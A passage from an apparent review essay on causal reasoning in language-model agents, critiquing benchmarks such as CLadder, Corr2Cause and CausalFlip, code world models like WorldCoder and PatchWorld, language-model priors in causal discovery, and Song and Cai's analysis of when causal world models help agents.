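Clarke and colleagues, however, report that every commercial model they tried on *CounterBench* (2025), a separate set of counterfactual questions, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while their random forest scored 79.1%. If this is right, success on CLadder does not carry over to similar questions. But the scores barely differ from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5.6 Sol, with or without reasoning, which could also be due to a fault in the prompt or the answer key. The paper doesn't rule this out.

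### Working from correlations alone

CLadder normally provides the causal graph, but Corr2Cause, introduced in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin et al., 2023), does not. Instead, the model reads a list of the correlations and independences among a few lettered variables and judges whether a causal statement must be true. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) quotes an item with four variables, A, B, C and D. All six pairs correlate, but B and D are independent given A, and so are C and D. The model has to judge whether A and B must have a common effect.

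1. B and D become independent once one knows A, so no arrow joins them. The same goes for C and D.
2. The other four pairs never become independent, so an arrow joins each of them.
3. One graph that fits is A → B, A → C, B → C and A → D. In this graph, C is a common effect of A and B.
4. Reversing the arrow between B and C gives another graph that fits, with exactly the same independences. Here A and B have no common effect.

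The answer is therefore no, because the evidence allows a common effect but does not require one. (Roy and Parbhoo say that the independences rule it out, which is a mistake.)

General knowledge doesn't help when the variables are just letters. In the original tests, 17 language models did little better than guessing. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 29.1 out of 100, a measure that penalises both false and missed "yes" answers. LLaMA-7B reached 92.0 after further training on about 200,000 examples, but the scores of models trained this way fell sharply when testers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. Renaming A as Z doesn't change the logic, so the models must have learned something about the wording.

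Newer scores are hard to interpret. Roy and Parbhoo report an F1 of 34.2 for GLM-5.1, a 2026 model, with its reasoning mode on. Its accuracy was 37.5%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. Yet they describe earlier results for two older reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, as strong. We can't tell from either result how the best current models would do. An agent that can run code would need little help from the language model, because only 543 acyclic graphs exist for four variables and a short program could check them all.

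### Fresh news, flipped pairs and hidden numbers

Another way to prevent recall is to ask about events that happened after a model's training. Roy and Parbhoo describe a test that Haoang Chi and colleagues built from fresh news in 2024. The leading models of the time did much worse on it than on older material. Some of the drop may be due to missing background knowledge, which makes events harder to explain. The test will also stop preventing recall once later models are trained on that news.

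In *CausalFlip*, Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) instead tried to stop models from answering by matching wording. They wrote pairs of similar questions with opposite answers. For example, will an increase in umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season? (No.) Will the monsoon season cause an increase in umbrella sales and traffic jams? (Yes.) They put one question from each pair in the training set and the other in the test set. A model that copied the answer to the most similar training question would get every test question wrong.

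CausalFlip tested only Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from 2024. After training on answers alone, the model scored 52% on questions about common causes, 64% on chains and 66% on common effects. Training on written reasoning steps as well raised these scores to 89%, 69% and 86%. Irrelevant sentences placed before those steps cut accuracy by an average of 16 points, so the wording still affected its answers. CausalFlip's questions also never state the causal graph, so the model has to know already that, for example, monsoons increase umbrella sales. CLadder was designed to prevent this reliance on recall.

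Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, use newly generated computer programs, which no model can have read about. They object that many so-called counterfactual questions reveal everything about the situation and so only require the model to run a calculation again with a different input. Their questions hide a number. One of their programs draws a whole number r from 2 to 8 and then does the following:

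- If x is more than 15 and r is less than 5, it returns x + r.
- If x is more than 15 and r is 5 or more, it returns r × x.
- If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x.

Suppose the program returned −4 when x was 10. What would it have returned, with the same r, if x had been 20? We first work out that r was 6, because r − 10 = −4. Then we change x to 20 and follow the second rule, which gives 120. This is the same procedure as keeping the dice rolls for the web service's slow response, except that here we can see from the program exactly how the hidden number affects the result. Other programs return only a remainder. If this one returned the remainder after division by 3, the first run would have returned 2, and r could have been 3 or 6. The right answer would then be the set of both possible results, 2 and 0.

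Vashishtha and colleagues report that hiding the number lowered the accuracy of strong models by 25 to 40%. OpenAI's o4-mini gave exactly the right set of answers for 76% of simple programs, but only 42% of programs with three hidden numbers. Claude 4 Sonnet did so for 61% and 59%. Both are 2025 models, and far stronger ones have appeared since. Part of the drop in accuracy also comes from the extra computation needed to work backwards through a program instead of running it forwards.

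The training experiments are better evidence about reasoning. Rewarding Qwen2.5-7B for correct answers on simple programs raised its score on new programs of the same kind from 14% to 68%. The model also got better at counterfactual word problems, although its extra training had included only code. Training it to imitate a stronger model's written solutions also helped on simple programs, but not on word problems or programs with "while" loops. Recall can't easily explain why practice with programs would help with word problems.

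### The kernel obstruction claim

Roy and Parbhoo argue that low scores on Corr2Cause have a mathematical cause that no amount of data or scale can remove. Their "kernel obstruction theorem" concerns a model that scores each possible answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. For a question x with a right answer y⁺ and a wrong answer y⁻, the difference in scores satisfies

$$s(x, y^+) - s(x, y^-) \le B\kappa\sqrt{2\delta}.$$

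Here B limits the size of the weights, κ limits the size of the features, and δ measures how much the features of the two answers differ. If κ = 1 and δ = 0.0002, the difference is at most 0.02B, so a difference of 1 requires B to be at least 50. Roy and Parbhoo estimate that δ shrinks in proportion to 1/d², where d is the number of variables. They conclude that fine-tuning, training on preferred answers, and putting examples in the prompt must all fail on large graphs.

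The inequality holds if the two answers' feature vectors have the same length, an unstated assumption of the proof. Applying it to language models is harder to justify, because the features stay fixed only under "lazy" training, in which a network adjusts the weights on its existing features without learning new ones. Roy and Parbhoo do not show that large language models learn this way, and they acknowledge that the obstruction might not apply to a network that learns new features.

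The argument would also rule out much easier tasks. By its estimate, two answers are nearly identical if they follow the same long text and differ in only a few words. That is true of "yes" and "no" after any long document, so the theorem would imply that it is just as hard to say whether a long contract mentions a particular town.

Their main example is also wrong. They say that the chain V₁ → V₂ → V₃ and the fork V₁ ← V₂ → V₃ produce identical lists of correlations but require opposite answers, and that the two graphs are not Markov equivalent. The graphs are Markov equivalent, and the paper's own overview figure calls them observationally equivalent. The correct answer in Corr2Cause depends on what must be true in every graph that fits the correlations, so identical lists always require the same answer.

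To test the theory, Roy and Parbhoo wrote 18,000 questions about graphs with 7 to 24 variables. The correct answer to all of them is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would score 100%. Their own method scored 83% in one table and 86% in another. A fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large averaged 52%, falling from 70% on the smallest graphs to 35% on the largest. Roy and Parbhoo attribute this decline to the obstruction. But in the full dataset, which consists mostly of training questions, the share of "yes" answers rises from 16% for 7 variables to 46% for 18 or more. A model that had learned to answer "yes" more often for larger graphs would show the same decline.

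Roy and Parbhoo's proposed remedy is to have a language model suggest several graphs, and then to ask it questions such as "does C change if somebody sets A?" An ordinary program chooses the questions that best separate the candidates and uses the answers to update the probability of each graph by Bayes's rule. They call the language model an "interventional oracle" and prove that the procedure finds the true graph if the oracle is right more than half the time. However, the oracle is the same language model reading the same list of correlations, and nobody carries out an intervention, so its answers add no new evidence.

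This produces false confidence when the candidate graphs are a chain and a fork. Suppose the program gives each graph a starting probability of 0.5 and assumes, as theirs does, that the language model is wrong 10% of the time. If the model guesses that C changes when somebody sets A, the probability of the chain rises to 0.9. After three answers that favour the chain, it is 0.999, although the correlations still fit both graphs equally well.

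The procedure raised GLM-5.1's F1 on the original Corr2Cause from 34.2 to 93.2, most likely because it breaks a hard problem into small questions and uses a program to track the answers. Such a method would be useful, but the result undermines the claim of impossibility, because the extra accuracy came from a language model whose weights had not changed. If real experiments replaced the oracle, the same procedure would be a sensible way to find causes.

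### What a score says about an agent

A high score on CLadder or executable counterfactuals shows that a language model can calculate with a causal model it is given. An agent running the web service gets logs, commands and error messages instead. It might correctly compute the effect of extra servers from a stated graph but never notice in the logs that traffic matters.

Reasoning and recall are not exclusive, either. An engineer who works out the effect of extra servers recalls a formula and applies it to new numbers. For an agent, it matters more whether its answers change when the causal structure changes and stay the same when only the wording does. The questions about load balancers with strong and weak effects on traffic check this, and a tester could add one with an unknown effect. Each time, the question is whether extra servers would reduce slow responses:

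| Load balancer | Correct answer | Manual agent | Agent that distrusts new load balancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A new one with a strong effect on traffic | No | Yes | No |
| A new one with a weak effect on traffic | Yes | Yes | No |
| A new one with an unknown effect on traffic | Cannot tell | Yes | No |

The last row matters because a yes-or-no test rewards a confident guess when the evidence is missing. Either shortcut produces the right answer half the time.

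A low score is weaker evidence, because testers usually question the language model without the tools the agent would have. Even when the model scores high, the agent may not act on those answers.

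## How can an agent be given an explicit causal model?

Unlike the questions in CLadder, a real web service does not come with a causal graph, so somebody has to build the model before an agent can calculate the effect of extra servers. Researchers have designed several systems that let the agent do much of this work itself. Most follow parts of the same loop, in which a language model supplies ideas and ordinary software does the calculating and checking.

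### Building a model and correcting it

| Step | What the language model does | What other software does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose variables | Reads documents and logs, and suggests variables such as traffic | Extracts their values | A confounder is missing |
| Propose structure | Suggests arrows or writes rules | Tests independences in the data | The data cannot check an arrow's direction |
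| Fit mechanisms | Suggests the form of an equation | Estimates the numbers | An unrecorded cause distorts them |
| Simulate actions | Lists actions worth trying | Runs the model and searches for a plan | Small errors add up over many steps |
| Act | Issues a command | Carries it out | The command shifts a variable when the model assumed it would fix it |
| Compare | Suggests why a prediction failed | Measures the error | Chance looks like a fault in the model |
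| Revise | Rewrites part of the model | Checks the new version against past records | The change fixes one case and breaks others |

Suppose the modelling agent has the right model for the original load balancer and keeps the extra servers on, expecting 30% of responses to be slow. Engineers then install the new load balancer without telling it, and the share of slow responses rises to 42%. After 20 requests, the agent can't be sure that anything has changed, because a rate measured on so few requests is often 10 percentage points too high or too low. After 200 requests, a gap of 12 points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

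The agent must then work out which mechanism has changed. If it looks only at the overall rate, it may wrongly conclude that extra servers no longer work as well and rewrite the mechanism for responses. If it checks each mechanism separately, it will find that responses are still slow 50% of the time in heavy traffic and 10% in light traffic, but that traffic is now heavy 80% of the time instead of 50%. Only the mechanism for traffic needs revising. The logs still don't show whether the service has become more popular or the servers are attracting users, but switching the extra servers off for a while would.

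Aryan and Liu include time in their causal function because effects can be delayed. New servers may take minutes to start, and an agent that compared its prediction with the result too early would change a model that was already right. Chen et al. (2025) run a similar loop in the survival game Crafter in *Causal-Aware Large Language Models*. Feedback from the game updates a structural causal model, which a reinforcement learning agent uses to choose actions in 22 tasks.

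### A simulator learned from pictures

In *Language Agents Meet Causality*, Gkountouras, Lindemann and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a causal model in the form of a neural network that learns from images. They used two simulated environments, GridWorld and iTHOR. GridWorld is an 8 × 8 grid where cars move forward when their traffic light is green and nothing is in the way. iTHOR is a kitchen with a microwave, a toaster, stoves, a cabinet, an egg and a plate. The cars in GridWorld can move while the agent does nothing, but the kitchen changes only when the agent acts.

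For each environment, the researchers recorded 10,000 sequences of 100 random actions. Every step consists of an image, a sentence such as "you toggled the cyan traffic light", and the image that followed. The system then works like this:

1. One network compresses each image into a short list of numbers (40 for GridWorld). At this stage a single number may mix a car's position with the colour of a light.
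2. A second network rearranges the list so that each number tracks only one variable. It relies on an earlier method, BISCUIT, which assumes that an action either affects a variable or leaves it alone, and that each variable has its own pattern of being affected. If a car and a light always responded to the same actions, the network would have no basis for separating them.
3. A transition model takes the separated numbers and an encoding of the action sentence, and predicts the next set of numbers. It can predict many steps ahead without drawing any images.
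4. A "causal mapper" learns from a small set of labelled images which numbers give, for example, the blue car's position.
5. Fixed rules turn these values into a sentence that a language model can read.
6. The language model, LLaMA 3 8B, rates the possible actions, and the simulator predicts the result of each. A tree search spends most of its effort on the sequences that the language model rates highly.

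In the baseline, the same language model predicted the results itself. Its prompt described the environment and its rules, the current state and the action, and gave two relevant examples.

| Percentage correct | With the learned simulator | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, result of 1 action | 95 | 39 |
| GridWorld, result of 8 actions | 76 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen, result of 1 action | 82 | 48 |
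| Kitchen, result of 4 actions | 63 | 11 |
| GridWorld, plans for goals up to 8 steps away | 42 | 6 |
| Kitchen, plans for goals up to 4 steps away | 44 | 11 |

The differences are large, but the comparison is uneven. The simulator had learned from a million images of each environment, while the language model, a small one from 2024, was given a description and two examples. Gkountouras and colleagues also did not test a simulator that learned from the same images without separating the variables. Their results therefore show that learning the environment helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from the causal structure.

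The structure made predictions worse when the action was to pick something up. The simulator predicted the result correctly 43% of the time, compared with 69% for the language model. The researchers think this is partly because they treated an object's three coordinates as independent variables, although picking up an egg, for example, changes all three together.

The method needs labels for some images, a description of every action, and, for planning, a list of the available actions. It also needs a lot of data. In GridWorld, the learned variables matched the true ones almost perfectly with a million images (an R² of 0.99), but the R² was 0.60 with 15,000. Few companies would let an agent issue a million random commands to a working web service. Random commands guarantee that no hidden factor influenced both the action and its result, and this guarantee is lost if the agent learns from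 the service's old logs instead.

### Models written as programs

A language model can also write a program that predicts what each action will do. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) called such programs Code World Models. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, explains that they are appealing because the language model writes the program but does not run it, so people can inspect the program, repeat its predictions exactly and check it independently.

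Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis introduced an early system of this kind, WorldCoder, in 2024. Its language model writes Python code for the state of the world, the effect of each action and the reward. As *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, the agent then only has to run the code to make a prediction, which takes much less computation than calling a large network. WorldCoder keeps a collection of candidate programs and mostly tries to improve those that are already accurate or that it has rarely revised.

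Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, applied the idea to board and card games:

1. The agent plays a few games at random and records them.
2. A language model reads the rules and the recordings, and writes functions that list the legal moves, update the game after a move, award points and determine what each player can see.
3. Ordinary software turns every recorded move into tests. Starting from the recorded position, the program must predict what came next.
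4. If a test fails, the language model receives the error report and revises the program. This continues until every test passes or the budget runs out.
5. A search algorithm uses the finished program to look ahead and choose moves.

In games such as poker, the language model also writes a function that guesses the hidden cards. If the recordings never reveal those cards, the tests run the program with the guessed cards and check whether it reproduces what the player saw.

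The system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of ten games. Four of the ten were new, so Gemini could not have read about them. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeated the comparison on a small scale, in a set of experiments that cost about two dollars in total. Programs that passed every test, combined with search, beat the language model that had written them by 29 games to 1 at Connect Four. In both comparisons, the player with the explicit model also had search and the direct player did not, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The language models had also read the rules, so they were translating a causal model from English into Python more than discovering one.

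Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, started from a recording of less than a minute of play. Instead of one long program, their language model wrote hundreds of short ones, which they call experts. One might say that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that pressing "left" on a platform gives the player a certain speed. Each expert i gives a probability p_i for every possible next observation o, and the system combines them using weights θ_i:

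$$p(o) \propto \prod_i p_i(o)^{\theta_i}$$

An expert that doesn't cover a variable gives every value the same probability, so it has no influence on the prediction for that variable. Suppose one expert gives a 90% chance that the player will fall and a faulty one gives 20%. With equal weights of 1, the combined chance is 69%. If the second expert is usually wrong about the recordings, fitting the weights might reduce its weight to 0.1, which would raise the combined chance to 89%. The system deletes experts whose weights are close to zero. A single long program has no comparable way to weaken one bad rule.

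The researchers tested PoE-World on two Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to reach a key, WorldCoder's program had fewer than 100 lines and predicted that the player could fly. PoE-World's program had over 4,000 lines and modeled how platforms and ladders restrict movement. Its agent was the only one to collect the key, while a standard reinforcement learning method failed even after 20 million steps. But the agent's planning was unreliable. It succeeded in five of nine attempts, and in four of nine on a rearranged version of the game. At Pong it lost by about 12 points on average, compared with 17 for WorldCoder. The researchers also had to adapt an object detector to each game by hand, so the agent did not choose its own variables.

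### Programs for worlds described in text

Language-model agents usually work from text that omits much of the environment. For instance, a closed drawer may hold an apple that no message has mentioned. *PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the language model write programs that maintain a "belief", a running record of what is probably true. One function updates the belief after an action, another predicts the next message, and a third corrects the belief when the actual message arrives.

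The language model sees at most 60 recorded steps, chosen to include both successes and failures for each type of action. An agent that has only seen drawers open will not learn that some are locked. Ordinary software then runs the program on other recordings and returns up to 16 of its worst errors to the model at a time. It accepts a repair only if the program does better on those recordings as a whole.

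Bai and colleagues tested PatchWorld in seven text environments, including mazes, online shopping and household tasks. The agent considered several actions, used the program to predict the result of each, and let a language model choose which action to take.

| Source of predictions | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None (an ordinary ReAct agent) | 74.4% |
| A language model | 75.7% |
| WorldCoder, adapted to text | 64.4% |
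| PoE-World, adapted to text | 69.3% |
| PatchWorld's simpler version | 76.4% |

PatchWorld's lead over the ordinary agent comes entirely from the mazes, where it scored 100% and the ordinary agent 83.3%. Without them, the ordinary agent would be slightly ahead, with an average of 72.9% against 72.4%. Every method's maze score is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests that there were very few test mazes. The saving in computation is clearer. Predicting with a language model took about 64,000 tokens per task, while running the program took none. Writing and repairing a program took about 450,000 tokens per environment, so the program uses fewer tokens in total if the agent does at least eight tasks in that environment.

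### When is a program causally right?

The rule about skulls in Montezuma's Revenge might look like this:

```
if touching(player, skull):
    player.alive = False
```

To simulate an intervention on the skull's position, we overwrite one value and leave the rule alone:

```
skull.x = 120                  # do(skull.x = 120)
if touching(player, skull):
    player.alive = False
```

A player standing at position 80 now survives, and one standing at 120 dies. But suppose the skull was at position 80 in every recording. The language model could then have written a different rule:

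```
if player.x == 80:
    player.alive = False
```

Both rules agree with every recording, but if the skull moves, the second is wrong about both the old position and the new one. More recordings with the skull in the same place would not distinguish the rules. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that a lookup table of past actions can also reproduce the recordings perfectly, so they check repairs on separate recordings. This check catches a program that has merely memorised its examples, but not the second rule if the skull is at 80 in the separate recordings too. The language model's background knowledge may help, since its training data describes many games in which skulls are deadly and few in which a particular spot is.

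Who chose the recorded actions also matters. If the actions were random, or if the recordings include everything that influenced the choice, then you can tell what an action does in a given situation from how often each result followed it there. Bai and colleagues' recordings meet the second condition because they come from a language-model agent whose messages are all on file. Logs from a human operator may not, because the operator may have reacted to traffic or some other confounder that the logs leave out.

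Some programs can also answer counterfactual questions. In Lehrach and colleagues' games, every function is deterministic, and all the randomness comes from an imaginary player called "chance", who rolls the dice and deals the cards. The program therefore has the same form as an SCM. We can find out what would have happened if a player had bet instead of folding by keeping the same deal and changing the decision. This is legitimate because a real deck has a definite order whatever the player does. We invented the web service's dice, so counterfactual answers from a program built on them lack this justification.

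### A model for one question

So far, each program has described a whole environment. Lionel Wong and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a language model could instead translate a situation described in ordinary language into a probabilistic program, a program that makes random choices and can work backwards from what somebody observed. The language model then only has to write the program, and separate software calculates the probabilities. For the web service, the program could be three lines long:

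```
heavy   = flip(0.5)
servers = flip(0.8 if heavy else 0.2)
slow    = flip(slow_rate[heavy, servers])
```

Here `flip(0.5)` is true half the time, and `slow_rate` holds the four probabilities of a slow response. If a user says that extra servers are running, the software should keep only the runs in which `servers` is true. If the user says that an engineer has just switched them on, the language model should replace the second line with `servers = True`. The results are 42% and 30%, as before. The calculation is exact in both cases, so any mistake would come from the translation.

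A program like this can be tailored to one question. Suppose an engineer has disabled the automatic rule, the extra servers are off, the last two responses were slow, and the agent must decide whether to add servers. If traffic stays the same over a few requests, the program needs one variable for traffic and one for each response. Two slow responses raise the probability of heavy traffic from 50% to 92%, because 0.7² is much larger than 0.2². The probability that the next response is slow is then 0.66 without extra servers and 0.47 with them.

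A small model is easy to check, but the language model has to decide what to leave out. If nobody mentions the new load balancer, the program will probably omit it and recommend extra servers even when they would do harm. Learning a probabilistic program from experience is harder still. *Code World Model* (2026) cites work by Aidan Curtis and colleagues, who used a language model to guide this learning in environments that the agent can only partly observe. Their method requires somebody to reveal the hidden states afterwards, which is possible in a simulator but rarely in a live service.

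### Asking a language model which way the arrow points

The most direct use of a language model's background knowledge is to ask it for the causal graph. *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) does this one pair of variables at a time. The prompt asks whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first, neither causes the other, or the model doesn't know. An algorithm for causal discovery, which searches for graphs that fit a set of data, can treat the answers as fixed requirements or as a prior, a starting probability for each graph. If D is the data, G a graph and λ the language model's answers, Bayes's rule gives

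$$\log P(G \mid D, \lambda) = \log P(D \mid G) + \log P(G \mid \lambda) + \text{constant}.$$

The language model's prior has the most influence where the data cannot correct it. Suppose the language model favours the wrong graph by 9 to 1, but each record is on average 1% more likely under the right one. After 1,000 records, the data favour the right graph by about 21,000 to 1, and the prior reduces this to about 2,300 to 1. But an arrow from traffic to servers fits the web service's logs exactly as well as the reverse arrow, so if the language model favours one direction by 9 to 1, the odds will still be 9 to 1 after a billion records.

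*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues against using language models this way at all. One of its objections is that adding a prior to a score based on data is mathematically unsound, because the score grows with the number of records and the prior does not. This is not a good objection when both terms are logarithms of probabilities, because adding them follows from Bayes's rule, and the data should count for more as they accumulate. The objection is better against methods that use an arbitrary rule to turn a language model's answers into penalties, since nobody knows how much weight such penalties deserve.

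Their experiments, which used GPT-4's answers as a soft prior on 14 small datasets, are more persuasive. When the prompts contained general background text from sources such as Wikipedia, most of GPT-4's errors remained in the final graph. Carefully edited prompts reduced the errors, but only because the people editing them already knew the right answers. Good published results may therefore overstate how well the method would work on a system that nobody understands yet.

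Wu and colleagues would let a language model guide the search for a graph, as long as a score based only on the data decides the result. They report that this found better graphs than traditional methods and existing methods that use language models. But the language model may still determine part of the graph. Their method starts by removing pairs of variables that the language model rates as very unlikely to be causally related. If the search can't restore those pairs, the language model's output alone rules out any arrows between them. And when two graphs fit the data equally well, standard scores rate them the same, so a search that starts from the language model's suggested graph may keep the arrow directions in it.

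### Should a language model ever decide an arrow?

Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) take a stricter view in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*. They argue that an agent should not supply arrows, directions, priors or constraints, because nobody could then tell whether an arrow in the finished graph came from the data, a common belief or a hallucination. They also warn that an agent might silently make small decisions, such as dropping a variable or lowering a threshold until a hidden cause appears. They would let an agent check the data, explain methods, run the chosen algorithm, describe its output and suggest assumptions, but a person would have to approve those assumptions.

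One example is a personality questionnaire with 50 questions and nearly 20,000 respondents. The algorithm found an arrow between two questions about openness. An agent may say that the arrow fits a hypothesis about abstract ideas, but it should not present this as a psychological mechanism or call a hidden variable "conscientiousness" as if the data had confirmed that label.

I think this rule is right for a scientific paper, where readers need to know what the data support, but too strict for an agent that has to decide within minutes whether to add servers. When the logs fit both directions of an arrow, an agent that can't use background knowledge must experiment or do nothing. Zheng and colleagues let a human expert supply the arrow, and the expert may have learned it from the same manual as the language model.

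An agent can record where each arrow in its causal model came from, so that it knows which arrows still need testing. If the language model proposes an arrow from traffic to the number of servers because "busy services usually scale up", the arrow is a guess, and the agent should test it before relying on it. If the arrow is instead based on a line in the service's settings that switches on extra servers in heavy traffic, an engineer can check that line. The settings don't show whether extra servers also attract traffic, so the agent would still have to look at the load balancer.

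## When does an explicit causal model make an agent act better?

Instead of building a causal graph, an agent could train a network on the web service's old logs to predict what follows each command, then issue the command with the best predicted result. This log-trained agent will sometimes do as well as one that builds a causal graph and sometimes much worse, depending partly on who issued the logged commands and what they knew at the time.

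### Learning from somebody else's decisions

Suppose the old logs record servers and response times but leave out traffic, which the existing rule responded to. A predictor trained on these logs will forecast 42% slow responses when the rule switches the extra servers on and 30% when it leaves them off. Both forecasts are correct while the rule controls the servers. But if an agent that cannot see traffic takes over, 30% of responses will be slow with the extra servers on and 45% with them off. An agent that relies on the predictor will therefore leave them off, expecting 30% of responses to be slow when 45% will be.

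In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A predictor trained on recordings of the expert's choices, but not on what the expert knew, learns that the opened box always contains the prize. If the predictor then chooses a box itself, it can only guess, but it still predicts the prize with certainty. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, because the predictor treats its own action as evidence of where the prize is. In the same way, the log-trained agent would infer from its own command to switch on servers that traffic was probably heavy.

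Their remedy is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions, which requires knowing the causal structure. Other remedies need no causal graph. The error disappears if the agent sees everything the expert saw, and experience can also correct it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) points out that a model can learn the structure of a task from recordings and then lose the delusion with a little further training on its own actions. Once the log-trained agent has switched the servers on and off for a while without seeing traffic, its own logs will show rates of 30% and 45%. An explicit causal model is therefore most valuable before the agent has much experience of its own, or where that experience would be hard to gain.

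### How large is the error?

Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, a conference paper that they released in October 2026, calculate the error for systems with linear equations and normally distributed noise. They divide the agent's environment into modules, such as payment and shipping. When the agent sets an action itself, the best possible predictor of past behaviour has a larger mean squared error than the correct causal predictor. The difference is

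$$\gamma^2 \lVert V\mu \rVert^2.$$

μ is the difference between the hidden factor's average when the records show the action and its average when the agent takes the action. V converts a change in the hidden factor into a change in the outcome, and γ scales that effect. With several hidden factors or outcomes, μ is a vector, V is a matrix, and the double bars denote the length of the resulting vector.

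Suppose that, in the old logs, extra servers were running when the service had on average 300 more users than usual, and that each extra hundred users adds 20 milliseconds to the response time. With users counted in hundreds, μ is 3, V is 20 and γ is 1, so the predictor is off by 60 milliseconds on average and its mean squared error is higher by 3,600. More logs of the same kind would not reduce these errors, because the formula already assumes unlimited data. If the hidden factor had half the influence, the increase in mean squared error would be a quarter as large.

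The error then spreads to whatever depends on the response time. Song and Cai multiply the effects along each causal path and add up the paths, so errors can grow, shrink or cancel as they spread. If each extra millisecond adds 0.5 requests to a queue, and each queued request causes 0.2 timeouts an hour, an error of 60 milliseconds becomes an error of 6 timeouts an hour. If slow responses also drive users away, preventing 0.04 timeouts an hour for each extra millisecond, this second path contributes −2.4 and reduces the total error to 3.6.

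A learned causal model also has errors, which spread along the same paths. Song and Cai prove that it still predicts better than the observational predictor if the error from the hidden factor is larger than a bound on the causal model's accumulated errors.

In simulations with no hidden influence (γ = 0), the true causal model had almost no advantage over a predictor of past behaviour, with squared errors of 0.040 and 0.043 respectively. With γ = 1, the predictor's error rose to 16.3 while the causal model's stayed at 0.040. In another simulation, the causal model's advantage fell by nearly half when the recorded action revealed more about the hidden factor. The advantage did not rise steadily with the length of the chain of modules. It was 3.39 at depth 1, 3.31 at depth 6 and 4.24 at depth 8.

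These results concern predictions, and a worse prediction does not always lead to a worse decision. An agent that overestimated every response time by 60 milliseconds would still choose the right command. The log-trained agent chooses wrongly because its forecast is 12 percentage points too high with extra servers and 15 too low without them.

### Household tasks and customer service

Song and Cai also built a system called Causal Compose. Each module records the agent's actions and the changes that followed. The system looks for actions in one module that lead to changes in another, and assembles these links into a causal graph. Before the agent acts, the system checks whether anything the action depends on is missing, predicts the action's effects, and sends the action back for revision if it finds a problem. After the action, it compares the prediction with the result.

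They tested it on ALFWorld, a set of 134 household tasks, and on τ-bench. In τ-bench, as *CAST* (2026) describes it, an agent uses software tools to handle requests from a simulated customer, such as cancellations and refunds, while following a company's rules. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

| | ALFWorld | τ-bench retail | τ-bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.79 | 38.10 | 18.19 |
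| Sequence-based world model | 37.31 | 33.33 | 33.33 |
| True causal structure supplied | 42.54 | 52.38 | 23.81 |
| Causal Compose | 49.55 | 54.86 | 39.05 |

Supplying the true causal structure raised the number of completed tasks in ALFWorld only from 56 to 57. It helped more in the retail tasks, but in the airline tasks the agent did worse with it than with the sequence-based model. Evidently, an agent given a correct graph will not necessarily use it well.

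In a separate τ-bench test, agents with the true graph completed 45% of tasks, and 75% when the prompt also highlighted the current goal. Highlighting the goal raised success from 45% to 60% for agents with a graph that the system had discovered. Song and Cai conclude that causal information has to be prominent when the agent makes a decision. But they report no test in which they highlighted the goal without supplying a graph, so a reminder of the goal might have helped just as much on its own.

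The wording of the prompt mattered too. Removing what Song and Cai call the "constraint verb" from the full prompt lowered the score from 54.29% to 48.57% in retail and from 38.57% to 27.81% in airline.

These differences come from few tasks. Song and Cai do not state how many of τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks (*MUA-RL*, 2025) they used. Of the 26 success rates in their main τ-bench results, 12 are exact multiples of 1/21. If each domain had 21 tasks, the true graph beat no world model by three tasks in retail, and Causal Compose beat the sequence-based model by about one in airline. The percentages in the goal-highlighting test are all multiples of 5, so the rise from 45% to 75% may have been from 9 to 15 tasks out of 20.

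ALFWorld is larger, but about one time in five, two equally good agents tested separately on 134 tasks would still differ by as much as Causal Compose and the agent with no world model did. The score of 49.55% doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks, unlike every other score in that comparison, so it is probably an average over several runs, while the other methods may have had only one. Song and Cai describe results without confidence intervals as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings.

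The paper also does not name the language model behind these agents. Each retail run cost about one cent, which suggests a small or inexpensive model. A stronger model might gain less from the graph because less of its content would be new to it.

It is also unclear whether the formula explains the gains. Song and Cai do not identify a hidden factor in ALFWorld or τ-bench that influenced both past actions and outcomes. Their sequence-based agent also differs from the theorem's ideal fitted predictor because it works from past sequences in its prompt. The graph may have served only as a checklist of prerequisites. One version with hand-written task structure but no control step completed 45.52% of the ALFWorld tasks, more than agents with the true causal graph did.

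### One positive trial is enough for an arrow

Causal Compose's formal rule keeps an arrow between two modules if at least one trial supports it, however many trials do not. Song and Cai prove that the chance of missing any true arrow is then at most

$$|E|\, e^{-Nqr},$$

where |E| is the number of true arrows and N is the smallest number of trials for any of them. The probability that the agent takes the relevant action in a trial is at least q, and the probability that the system then detects the response is at least r. With 10 true arrows, 20 trials and qr = 0.3, the chance of missing one is at most 2.5%.

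The theorem does not limit the number of false arrows, so a graph with an arrow between every pair of modules would satisfy it. Suppose two unrelated modules happen to change together in 5% of trials. The chance that the rule has added an arrow between them rises from 64% after 20 trials to 99% after 100. Requiring support in at least 15 of 100 trials would nearly always exclude this false arrow and keep a true one with qr = 0.3.

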